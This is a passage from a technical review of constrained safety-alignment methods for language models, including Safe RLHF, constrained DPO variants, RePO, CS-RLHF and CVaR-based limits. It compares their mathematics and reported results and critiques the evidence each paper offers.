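These results don't rely on the cost model's scores, so they are much stronger evidence than a falling average cost would be. GPT-4 wasn't used to train the policy. The human judges were less independent, because crowdworkers had also supplied the training labels. If the judges and labelers overlooked the same harms, neither the cost model nor the 2.45% figure would reflect them.

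Scores from a cost model trained on data from all three rounds show a similar pattern. Alpaca-7B's responses were split about evenly between costs above and below zero. The first two rounds lowered the costs, and the third mostly raised reward while keeping most responses below zero cost. Dai and colleagues explain the third round's change by saying that the policy was already safe enough, so the multiplier $\lambda$ no longer pushed it to become safer.

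It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the limit, because every round also brought new prompts, labels, and reward and cost models. Dai and colleagues did not run a parallel series of three rounds with the same data and a fixed weight on cost. In one of two narrower comparisons, they had people give a single overall preference between first-round responses and trained a policy on those preferences by ordinary RLHF. That policy became noticeably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. This result supports keeping two separate scores, but it doesn't test whether $\lambda$ needs to change during training.

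### Does an adaptive multiplier beat a fixed one?

Dai and colleagues also trained policies on $r - \nu c$, with the weight $\nu$ fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100, and had GPT-4 compare each policy's answers with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 and below favored helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 and above did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but improved less than Safe RLHF.

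Theory says that the best fixed weight should do just as well, as it did in the toy case. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, start from the known solution to the penalized problem. For any fixed $\lambda$, the best policy is

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

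They show that if at least one policy has a cost strictly below the limit, then for some value of $\lambda$ this formula gives the policy that solves the constrained problem. So if training finds the best policy in both cases, an adaptive multiplier is only a way to find that value.

The right weight on cost is easy to miss. Suppose, for example, that the reference model is equally likely to refuse a request (reward 0, cost −2) or comply with it (reward 2, cost 2), and the limit on the average cost is zero. The right weight is then 0.5.

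| Weight on cost | β = 1: complies, average cost | β = 0.1: complies, average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60%, 0.4 | 98%, 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 50%, 0 | 50%, 0 |
| 0.6 | 40%, −0.4 | 2%, −1.9 |

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value in Safe RLHF, a slightly wrong weight makes the policy almost always comply with a given prompt or almost always refuse it. A real policy answers thousands of prompts, which switch between compliance and refusal at different weights, so its overall behavior changes more gradually. Still, neighboring weights in the comparison differed by at least a factor of two, and the best weight could easily lie between 1 and 2.

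The two methods may also differ in more than the multiplier. As written, the fixed-weight score is not divided by $1+\nu$, so the KL penalty would count for very little next to a cost multiplied by 100. Dai and colleagues also report no repeated runs, so it is hard to tell whether the adaptive multiplier's advantage over weights of 1 and 2 is real or ordinary variation. The comparison does support the practical claim that an adaptive multiplier found a good balance without a search, while seven guesses at a fixed weight did not.

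Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) later tested that claim more directly in *Safe RLHF-V*, which extended the method to models that take images as well as text. They trained Qwen2-VL-7B with a range of fixed multipliers, then with an adaptive multiplier started at each of the same values, and had GPT-4o judge the results. The results with a fixed multiplier depended heavily on its value, and at the extremes the model produced gibberish. When the multiplier was adaptive, the trained model beat the original model about 70% of the time on both helpfulness and safety, almost regardless of the starting value of $\lambda$.

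But Ji and colleagues found that ordinary adaptive updates to $\lambda$ could make an image model collapse, so they put a ceiling on $\lambda$. In the training run they plot, $\lambda$ quickly hit the ceiling and stayed there while the cost came down. After that, $\lambda$ oscillated and finally fell to zero. While $\lambda$ is at its ceiling, the method is the same as training with a fixed weight, so the weight on the cost cannot increase even if the cost is still over the limit.

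### Training without reinforcement learning

PPO takes a lot of memory and compute because it has to keep several large networks loaded and generate new text at every step. Most of the alternatives replace it with direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that trains a policy on comparisons by ordinary supervised learning.

DPO uses the formula for $\pi_\lambda$ in reverse. With no cost term, the formula gives the best policy for any reward, so we can also solve it for the reward that would make a given policy the best one. That reward is $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus an amount that depends only on the prompt. The extra amount cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, so the policy can take the reward model's place in the Bradley-Terry loss:

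$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_{\text{better}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{better}} \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_{\text{worse}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{worse}} \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO is convenient because a term cancels when two responses are compared, but the same cancellation leaves a cost model without a zero point when it learns only from rankings. DPO alone therefore can't be used to tell whether a policy is over its cost limit, and each constrained version of DPO has to address this.

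Constrained DPO keeps the cost model. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) score existing responses with a trained reward model $r$ and cost model $c$, then relabel each pair to prefer the response with the higher $r - \lambda c$. They run DPO on the new labels, measure the resulting policy's average cost, adjust $\lambda$ and repeat. They tested the trained policies on 2,000 BeaverTails prompts with a cost limit of zero.

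| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO on helpfulness only | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 |

The version with $\lambda$ at 0.4 got far more reward than Beaver-v1 while meeting the same limit. But Liu and colleagues started from Llama 2 and Beaver-v1 came from the older LLaMA, so part of the gap may be due to the starting models. All the scores also came from learned models.

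Dai and colleagues trained Beaver-v1 with a cost limit of zero, but its average cost on the test prompts was more than 11 points below that limit. The policy probably gave up more helpfulness than the limit required. This may be because $\lambda$ fell too slowly, or because the test prompts differ from the training mix, which included ordinary requests.

Primal-dual DPO removes the need for a separate reward model. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) first train a model on helpfulness comparisons with ordinary DPO. They then use the ratio between its probabilities and the reference model's as the reward when training the final policy on harm comparisons. In their theoretical version, annotators label sampled responses as safe or unsafe, and the log-odds of an unsafe label estimate the cost. If 73% of annotators call a response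 unsafe, its estimated cost is about 1. In practice, they either fixed $\lambda$ at a value from 1 to 4 or adjusted it with a cost model released by the Peking University group.

Du and colleagues also varied the limit in the adaptive version, and the results moved a great deal.

| Cost limit | Harmlessness (negative of cost) | Helpfulness (reward) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.47 | −12.34 |
| 1.495 | −3.05 | −9.96 |
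| 1.5 | −4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.6 | −5.63 | 1.66 |

Loosening the cost limit from 1.495 to 1.5 raised the reward by 5.7 points. At the true optimum, $\lambda$ is the reward gained per point of extra cost allowed. Du and colleagues capped $\lambda$ at 10, so this change should have raised the reward by at most about 0.05. The models that scored the test responses may use a different scale from those used in training, but the scales are unlikely to differ by a factor of 100. Each run lasted only 20 steps, so the differences probably reflect how far each run happened to get.

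The table is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that adjusting $\lambda$ improves on fixing it. With $\lambda$ fixed at 3, the method scored 10.60 for harmlessness and 0.14 for helpfulness on the same test set. Both scores are better than those of the adaptive version at the limit Du and colleagues recommend, 1.495.

SACPO, short for Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Policy Optimization, splits the problem into two ordinary training runs. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, rely on the fact that the exponential of a sum is a product:

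$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r - \lambda c}{\beta}\right) = \exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{-\lambda c}{\beta}\right)$$

A developer can therefore train for helpfulness first and then for safety, using the helpful model as the new reference model and a KL penalty of $\beta/\lambda$ instead of $\beta$. In theory, the order makes no difference. The two stages can use different prompts, and one can use comparisons while the other uses KTO, a related method that learns from single responses marked good or bad. But the developer must choose $\lambda$ beforehand, and nothing in training checks whether the choice was right. One released SACPO model used a penalty of 0.025 in the safety stage, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 4 if $\beta$ was 0.1.

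SafeDPO, by Kim and colleagues, has no multiplier. As *BSO* (2026) describes it, the method changes the data. If people preferred a harmful response to a safe one because it was more helpful, SafeDPO swaps the two, so the safe response is always marked as preferred. It also adds a margin to the loss for mixed pairs, which have one safe and one harmful response. By that description, a pair of two harmful responses keeps its original order, and training still favors the more helpful one. In Safe RLHF's first round, such pairs outnumbered mixed pairs by almost three to one.

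### Finding the multiplier in advance

One-shot dualization, the method that Huang and colleagues built on their result, computes the right $\lambda$ before training starts. They had the reference model write 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and scored the responses with the released Beaver models. They could then predict the average cost of a policy trained with a given $\lambda$ by giving each response the weight $\exp((r - \lambda c)/\beta)$ and taking the weighted average cost. This average never increases as $\lambda$ rises, so a quick search over $\lambda$ finds the value that meets the limit. One round of DPO on relabeled pairs is then enough to train the policy.

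They also replaced the absolute limit on cost with a requirement that the policy improve on the reference model by a chosen margin. Any amount that the cost model adds equally to all responses to a prompt then cancels out, so the method still works with a cost model trained only on rankings. But the method no longer specifies how harmful the final policy may be, because that depends on how harmful the reference model was.

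Huang and colleagues tried eight margins, from −1.4 to 5.4, and the trained policies' improvements closely matched the predictions. They used the same cost model to make the predictions and measure the results, so the match shows that the mathematics works on learned cost, but not whether it works on true harm. In more independent comparisons by GPT-4, their policies had the best balance of helpfulness and safety among the methods tested, which included Beaver-v1 but not the later Beaver models.

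The calculation can miss harmful responses that are rare in the reference model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a response that scores one point higher gets about 22,000 times the weight, so the prediction for each prompt depends mostly on the best-scoring of its 128 samples. If the reference model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, the samples will probably not include it. But training could make that answer common if its reward is high enough and the cost model scores it as safe.

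*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* introduces LARA, which finds $\lambda$ in much the same way but doesn't train the policy. In its simplest form, a frozen model writes several answers to each prompt and the system returns the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$. Changing the limit requires only a new search for $\lambda$, but each answer takes more compute to produce.

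In tests with Llama-3.2-3B, the search gave a $\lambda$ of 0.6. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* reports that smaller values broke the limit and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily, as the theory predicts. Learned models again scored both harm and helpfulness, and the cost model was trained only on rankings, so its zero point is uncertain. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the answers hardly changed as $\lambda$ went from 0 to 0.6 to 2.

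The paper attributes the discrepancy to the judge, GPT-4o-mini. Its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned scores, which suggests that it partly merges the two into a general rating of quality. Du and colleagues found that GPT-4 similarly tended to rate safer models as more helpful. But GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings did rise with $\lambda$ for a different method, which steers the model token by token. So it could detect changes in harmlessness, and at least some of the improvement that the cost model recorded in the first method may not be real.

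### How the alternatives compare

| Method | How the policy changes | How λ is set | What checks the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | PPO on new responses | adjusted at every step | cost model |
| Constrained DPO | DPO on relabeled pairs | adjusted between runs | cost model |
| Primal-dual DPO | DPO for helpfulness, then a modified DPO for harm | fixed, or adjusted during training | cost model, if adjusted |
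| SACPO | one run for helpfulness, one for safety | chosen beforehand | nothing during training |
| SafeDPO | DPO on reordered pairs | no λ | nothing during training |
| One-shot dualization | DPO on relabeled pairs | computed before training | prediction from the reference model's responses |
| LARA | no training | computed from a small set of prompts | cost model, on sampled responses |

Methods that need less compute than Safe RLHF have not clearly outperformed it. Wachi and colleagues report that SACPO improved Alpaca-7B more than Safe RLHF did in both helpfulness and harmlessness. Du and colleagues later ran a broader comparison that included Beaver-v3, a model trained with Safe RLHF. On prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, Beaver-v3 beat SACPO, SafeDPO, one-shot dualization and their own method, primal-dual DPO, both on learned scores and in GPT-4's judgment. Primal-dual DPO had better learned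 scores than Beaver-v3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* reports that a policy trained with Safe RLHF had the best overall balance, both on learned scores and on GPT-4o-mini's scores.

Beaver-v3 was trained on three rounds of new prompts and labels, while Du and colleagues trained their models on a fixed set of about 27,000 comparisons. Beaver-v3's lead over those models may therefore be due as much to the extra data as to PPO. The comparison with LARA is less affected by this problem because it used newly trained models throughout, but it shows only that training a policy works better than choosing among a frozen model's answers.

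### Llama 2's switch, and what developers do now

Meta had already trained Llama 2, released in 2023, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. If a prompt was marked as likely to draw an unsafe answer, or if a response's safety score fell below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, training used the safety score alone. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score alone. Dai and colleagues cite Llama 2 as an example of balancing the two aims by hand.

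Unlike a limit on the average, this switch applies to each response separately. A response that triggers it gets no credit for helpfulness, and other very safe responses can't offset it. But on an unmarked prompt, a harmful response that the safety model scores at 0.2 is rewarded only for its helpfulness. Under Safe RLHF, its cost would still affect the training signal, as long as $\lambda$ was not close to zero.

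A major developer used separate scores to train Llama 2, but with no cost limit or multiplier. The experiments with cost limits described here used openly available models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models. These experiments don't show how developers train leading models, or whether any of those developers uses a constrained cost model.

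## Limiting the average, every response or the worst cases

Safe RLHF limits the average cost of the policy's responses, so very low costs on some responses can offset high costs on others. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, the policy's answer to one prompt has a cost of −10 and its answer to another has a cost of +5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, even though the cost model scores one of the two answers as harmful.

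### How much harm an average allows

Suppose a share $p$ of responses has a cost of $h$ and the rest have a cost of $-s$. The average meets a limit of zero as long as

$$p\,h - (1-p)\,s \le 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p \le \frac{s}{h+s}$$

If harmful responses have a cost of +10 and safe ones −3, an average limit of zero allows up to 23% of responses to be harmful. If the safe ones have a cost of −12.5, it allows up to 56%. Peng and colleagues measured an average cost of −12.5 across all responses from Beaver-v1, the model from the first round of Safe RLHF, so its safe responses alone must average even lower.

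Under a limit on average cost, a policy that learns to refuse more emphatically can give harmful answers more often elsewhere, because the lower cost of its refusals offsets them. A stricter limit only partly fixes this. With a limit of −3, as in the later rounds of Safe RLHF, no responses can have a cost of +10 if the safe ones have a cost of −3, but 42% can if the safe ones have a cost of −12.5.

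Training can produce this outcome in two ways. First, while $\lambda$ is high, training rewards a nine-point drop in cost equally wherever it happens. Lowering the cost of a refusal from −3 to −12 counts as much as lowering the cost of a harmful answer from +9 to 0, and it may be easier. Second, once the average is under the limit, $\lambda$ falls, which reduces the penalty on every remaining harmful answer.

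To see whether this happens in practice, Peng and colleagues chose three sets of training prompts, on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was above zero, near zero and below zero. On the third set, nearly half of its answers still had positive costs. They trained the model on each set five times. Safe RLHF made little further progress on safety on the third set. Near the end of training, about a third of the responses in a batch of 128 still had costs above zero, while their own method left only a few. Because they picked the prompts to create the problem, the experiment doesn't show how common safety compensation is on an ordinary mix of prompts.

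### Penalizing only the costs above zero

Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), counts a response's cost only if it is positive:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(c(x,y),\,0)\big]$$

In the example with two prompts, the costs of −10 and +5 become 0 and 5. Their average is 2.5, so the penalty still applies. The new average can reach zero only if no response has a cost above zero. This is the same per-response limit that Dai and colleagues first stated and then relaxed.

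At each training step, RePO splits the batch by cost. Responses with a cost of zero or less contribute only their reward. For the others, RePO uses the same mixture of reward and cost as Safe RLHF. It then updates the penalty weight:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \min\big(\lambda + \alpha \cdot \text{average of } \max(c, 0),\; \lambda_{\max}\big)$$

The amount added is never negative, so $\lambda$ never falls. Peng and colleagues point out that $\lambda$ is no longer a Lagrange multiplier in the usual sense. The standard theory requires at least one policy strictly inside the limit, but no policy can be, because an average of positive parts can't go below zero. There may be no finite $\lambda$ at which the best policy meets the limit exactly, so in theory $\lambda$ may have to keep rising.

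In practice, the RePO experiments capped $\lambda$ at 15 for Alpaca-7B and at 80 for Llama3.2-3B. The Alpaca run started with $\lambda$ at 1 and $\alpha$ at 0.1, so if positive costs had kept averaging 6 per response, $\lambda$ would have reached its cap in about 24 steps. Once $\lambda$ reaches the cap, RePO trains with a fixed penalty on positive costs, and a large enough reward can still outweigh it.

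Peng and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama3.2-3B on the Alpaca examples, then trained it on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. They used the reward and cost models that the Peking University group released with Beaver-v1 both to train the model and to score the test responses below.

| Starting model | Method | Change in average reward | Average cost | Share with cost of 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
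| Alpaca-7B | none | – | 6.24 | 44.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% |
| Llama3.2-3B | none | – | 7.51 | 41.6% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% |
| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% |

The Llama3.2-3B run with Safe RLHF clearly shows safety compensation on an ordinary test set. Its average cost was almost 7 points below the limit, yet 23% of its responses had costs above zero. RePO reduced that share to under 9% without lowering the average reward. GPT-4o also rated RePO's models the safest of the three.

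RePO's average cost was also lower than Safe RLHF's, even though it doesn't reward lowering a cost below zero. A policy that learns to refuse probably gets very low costs as a side effect.

Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the positive-part rule alone, but the runs differed in other ways. For Alpaca-7B, the Safe RLHF model was the released Beaver-v1, which another group had trained with other settings. For Llama3.2-3B, they trained both models, but they used a learning rate 2.5 times as high for RePO and list a reduced reward scale of 0.05 only for RePO. A lower reward scale gives cost more influence with or without the positive-part rule. They also kept $\lambda$ at 1 or more in the Safe RLHF run, so cost always had at least half the weight, and a vanishing $\lambda$ can't explain the harmful responses that remained. The experiment on the three sets of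 prompts is better evidence for the mechanism, while the table shows that the whole recipe worked well as judged by the cost model.

*Every Sample Counts* (2026) provides related evidence from supervised fine-tuning, where it sets limits on the probability of each training answer instead of on a learned cost. In its tests with Llama 2, limits on the average made refusals of unsafe prompts more likely, but less consistently than limits on each sample did. The model trained with limits on each sample refused 99.8% of prompts in the safety test. The stricter limits also made it less helpful, and it won only 45% of comparisons with the base model on AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model follows ordinary instructions.

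RePO's penalty depends on both how often costs rise above zero and how far. One response in a hundred with a cost of +10 adds as much as ten in a hundred with a cost of +1. A developer who cares only about frequency could use a chance constraint, which caps the probability of crossing a threshold. Chance constraints date from the 1950s, and *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) applies them to fine-tuning language models.

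### A fixed penalty on the average

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also penalize only positive values, but they take the average first. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \max\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - d,\; 0\big)$$

together with the usual KL penalty. The weight $\lambda$ stays fixed throughout training. With costs of −10 and +5 and a limit of zero, RePO's penalty is $2.5\lambda$. CS-RLHF's is zero, because the average is already below the limit. Safety compensation therefore remains possible, and Pandit and colleagues say that their objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)".

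CS-RLHF's cost model reduces the problem. It is a classifier that estimates the probability of harm, so costs lie between 0 and 1 and no response can have a cost far below the rest. If the average cost is at most $d$, at most a share $d/t$ of responses can have a cost of $t$ or more. A limit of 0.05 would allow at most 10% of responses to have a cost of 0.5 or more, but a limit of 0.5 would allow half of all responses to have a cost of 1 if the others had a cost of 0. Pandit and colleagues use 0.5 as the line between safe and unsafe responses in one of their experiments.

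**What the certificate covers.** "Certifiable" refers to a theorem about the average cost. If no reward exceeds $R$ and the fixed weight is at least $R/\epsilon$, the policy that maximizes the objective has an average cost of at most $d + \epsilon$ and an average reward at least as high as that of the best policy within the limit. The cost bound holds because a policy whose average cost was more than $\epsilon$ over the limit would have a penalty above $R$, and so a negative objective. A policy within the limit has no penalty and an objective of at least zero, so the policy over the limit can't be the one that maximizes the objective.

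That last step assumes that average rewards are never negative. The theorem allows rewards between $-R$ and $R$, which requires a weight twice as large. With a weight of 30, the highest in Pandit and colleagues' experiments, and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the guarantee would require all rewards to lie between −1.5 and 1.5. They say they chose a moderate $\lambda$ by experiment and didn't use $R$.

The theorem also applies only to the exact best policy, and nobody knows how close PPO comes to it. The guarantee doesn't cover individual responses or harm that the cost model fails to score.

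Pandit and colleagues built their cost model by fine-tuning the last six layers of Llama-2-7B-chat, plus a new output layer, on 2,500 labeled pairs of prompts and responses. The examples included harmless answers, safe answers with alarming words such as "ethical hacking", and harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They dropped rankings, arguing that rankings can push a safe answer's cost above zero. With $K$ responses to a prompt, there are $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons but only $K$ labels, so the comparisons outweigh the labels as $K$ grows. In their toy example with five responses, an answer labeled safe ends up with a cost of +0.1.

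The example doesn't match Safe RLHF's loss, which includes two label terms for every comparison, so the labels gain weight at the same rate as the rankings. If each comparison has one label term and the safer answer stays at the toy example's cost of −0.9, the other safe answer settles at −0.45, which still counts as safe. A second example in the same paper puts the safe answer in the position that Safe RLHF's loss assigns to the more harmful one, so the loss penalizes a correct ordering.

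Pandit and colleagues' evidence that the older cost model overreacts to certain words is stronger. When an answer told a novelist to have a character call a locksmith, the model scored it as unsafe. They also had experts check the responses that each cost model passed as safe, using 1,000 prompts.

| Responses from | Cost model | Passed as safe | Harmful, according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF's | 94 | 8 |
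| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF's | 786 | 72 |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF's | 230 | 13 |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF's | 898 | 56 |

The experts confirmed that at least 714 of Safe RLHF's responses were safe, but the older cost model passed only 86 safe ones, so it wrongly rejected at least 628. The new model avoided most of those errors, but it also passed nine times as many harmful responses from Safe RLHF. The two models were about equally reliable in what they passed: 8.5% of the responses the older model passed were harmful, compared with 9.2% for the new one.

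These figures are hard to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' results, in which the older cost model scored 91% of Beaver-v1's responses as safe. Pandit and colleagues' test prompts included jailbreaks, which could explain part of the difference.

People compared the trained models' answers on 1,172 prompts. For harmlessness, they preferred CS-RLHF to Safe RLHF 677 times, preferred Safe RLHF 455 times and called the rest ties. They preferred CS-RLHF to SACPO 554 times and SACPO 509 times, a difference that chance could easily produce. CS-RLHF changed both the cost model and the objective, so these comparisons can't show whether the fixed penalty helped. Pandit and colleagues leave that question to future work.

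They compared a penalty weight $\lambda$ that varied between 3 and 10 with one fixed at 30. With the varying weight, many answers to jailbreaks stayed on the unsafe side of 0.5. With the fixed weight, their own cost model placed every answer on the safe side, but many answers had become unhelpful. Because the fixed weight was also much larger, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a multiplier should adapt.

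### Limiting the worst cases

A developer can also keep a limit on an average but apply it only to the worst responses. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average of the worst given fraction of outcomes. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in general, defines it for costs as

$$\text{CVaR}_{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\int_{1-\epsilon}^{1} Q(q)\, dq$$

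where $Q(q)$ is the cost at quantile $q$. If we line up all responses from lowest cost to highest, $Q(0.95)$ is the cost of the response 95% of the way along. With $\epsilon$ at 0.05, the formula averages everything from there to the end.

The result depends heavily on the chosen fraction. Suppose that 1% of responses cost +10 and the rest cost −3. The worst 5% then consist of one part at +10 and four parts at −3:

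$$\frac{1 \times 10 + 4 \times (-3)}{5} = -0.4$$

This meets a limit of zero, but the worst 1% of responses average +10 and so exceed it. The table also shows how many responses at +10 each version of the limit would allow.

| Limited to zero | Value in the example | Harmful share allowed if safe responses cost −3 | If they cost −12.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all responses | −2.87 | 23% | 56% |
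| Worst 10% | −1.7 | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| Worst 5% | −0.4 | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| Worst 1% | +10 | 0.23% | 0.56% |

Safety compensation still occurs under a CVaR limit, but only within the worst 5% of responses, where safe responses offset harmful ones at the same rate as in the full average. The limit therefore allows 5% as many harmful responses as a limit on the full average. To rule out harm that occurs once in 10,000 responses, the worst-case fraction has to be about 1 in 10,000.

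A smaller fraction is harder to measure. In a batch of 128, the worst 1% is a single response, and most batches would contain no example of a harm that occurs once in 10,000 responses. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) makes the same point about CVaR methods and trains a separate sampler to find bad outputs. HC-RLHF, the earlier method from Chittepu and colleagues, deals with uncertainty from limited samples but still limits the overall average.

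### Comparing the whole distribution

RAD, the 2026 method from Chittepu and colleagues, uses first-order stochastic dominance to compare a model with the reference model. By this standard, one model is at least as safe as another if its cost is no higher at any quantile, including the median, the 90th percentile and the worst response.

Full dominance is a demanding condition, and two models often can't be ranked by it because each is better at some quantiles. RAD uses a looser constraint:

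$$\int_0^1 w(q)\, \max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\pi}(q),\; 0\big)\, dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

The difference inside the brackets is how much the policy has lowered the cost at quantile $q$. The weights $w(q)$ average 1 and set how much each quantile counts. Chittepu and colleagues set the total improvement required, $\kappa$, to 10.

The weights link RAD to spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of the quantiles that never give worse outcomes less weight than better ones. Equal weights give the ordinary average. A weight of 10 on the worst 10% and zero on the rest gives the CVaR of the worst 10%. Other choices, such as $w(q) = 2q$, raise the weight gradually. A developer can make the constraint more or less cautious by changing only the weight function.

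However, the constraint counts the quantiles where the policy improved and ignores those where it got worse. Suppose the reference model gives 90% of its responses a cost of −1 and the other 10% a cost of +9. The table shows two possible policies, with all quantiles weighted equally.

| | Best 90% of responses | Worst 10% | Average cost | Improvement counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −1 | 9 | 0 | – |
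| Policy A | −13 | 20 | −9.7 | 10.8 |
| Policy B | −13 | 100 | −1.7 | 10.8 |

Both policies satisfy the constraint, even though their worst responses are far more harmful than the reference model's. Neither would meet the limit of −10 on the average that Chittepu and colleagues set for their Safe RLHF baseline.

Putting all the weight on the worst 10% would also reject both, but the same thing can happen within that group. If half of it moved from +9 to −15 and the other half from +9 to +33, the constraint would count an improvement of 12, while the CVaR stayed at 9.

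In Chittepu and colleagues' analysis, the fall in the risk measure equals the improvements minus the reversals for any choice of weights. Reversals are the weighted increases in cost at quantiles where the policy has a higher cost than the reference model. Their guarantee that the risk falls by at least $\kappa$ holds only if the reversals vanish. They say that this typically happens as training converges, but they report only the net difference between improvements and reversals.

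Training may discourage reversals even though the constraint doesn't. RAD gives a response credit for each quantile that its cost doesn't exceed, and more credit at quantiles where a lower cost would add to the counted improvement. A response at +20 or +100 misses the credit that low-cost responses get, so training makes both less likely. But if both are worse than the reference model's costs at those quantiles, the constraint doesn't make training discourage +100 more than +20, apart from a small effect of smoothing in the algorithm.

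### What RAD achieved

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on BeaverTails data with seven choices of weights and three random seeds for each. They report the share of responses that the cost model scored as safe, as well as comparisons on HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful. The table leaves out ties, and each ± is a standard deviation across seeds.

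| RAD version | Safe responses, by the cost model | Less harmful than Safe RLHF's | More harmful than Safe RLHF's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 92% ± 5 | 38.0% ± 6.9 | 39.8% ± 8.4 |
| 90th percentile only | 88% ± 10 | 39.6% ± 10.6 | 31.8% ± 9.7 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 97% ± 0 | 28.6% ± 7.8 | 24.9% ± 6.6 |
| Linear | 94% ± 3 | 34.2% ± 2.8 | 28.9% ± 13.4 |
| Power | 96% ± 1 | 30.4% ± 2.0 | 20.7% ± 2.7 |
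| Exponential | 96% ± 1 | 28.0% ± 6.1 | 19.9% ± 2.2 |
| Wang (a rule from insurance pricing) | 96% ± 0 | 24.7% ± 1.7 | 25.5% ± 8.1 |

The cost model scored 7% of Safe RLHF's responses as harmful, compared with 3% for the CVaR version. With equal weights, RAD did no better than Safe RLHF, so comparing whole distributions wasn't enough on its own. The improvement probably came from the extra weight on high costs.

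The CVaR version had a lower average cost than Safe RLHF among its worst responses but a higher average cost overall. This fits the design, because making an already safe response safer does not help satisfy the constraint. The CVaR version's responses also lost more often to Safe RLHF's on the learned reward, while the power, exponential, Wang and equal-weight versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

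The results from the independent judge were mixed. The power version beat Safe RLHF by about 10 percentage points with little variation between seeds, and the exponential version did nearly as well. The gap between the CVaR version and Safe RLHF was less than 4 points, which is smaller than the spread of either figure. The version that targets only the 90th percentile had the lowest share of safe responses according to the cost model but won the most comparisons on HarmBench, though its results varied a great deal. Safe RLHF and every other version clearly beat the starting model.

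These experiments support giving extra weight to high costs, but three seeds and one small model are too little evidence to show which weights are best. The experiments also don't test very rare harms, since a CVaR limit on the worst 10% of responses can still be met when one response in a hundred is harmful.

### Applying CVaR to reward

Some researchers apply CVaR to a single reward, without a separate cost. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) begin training on full batches, then gradually drop the best-scoring responses until only the worst fraction remains. The full batches let the policy learn from good responses before it concentrates on bad ones.

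The study used GPT-2 to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative openings, its method reached an average sentiment score of −0.44, compared with −1.16 for ordinary RLHF. It also produced less toxic text on two other tasks. However, because the method uses a single score, a response can land in the worst group for being either harmful or merely unhelpful, and a developer can't limit harm separately.

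Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one policy that takes the fraction as an input, so a developer can change it after training. On a safety task scored by a released cost model, the policy came within 0.05 points of models trained separately for each fraction.

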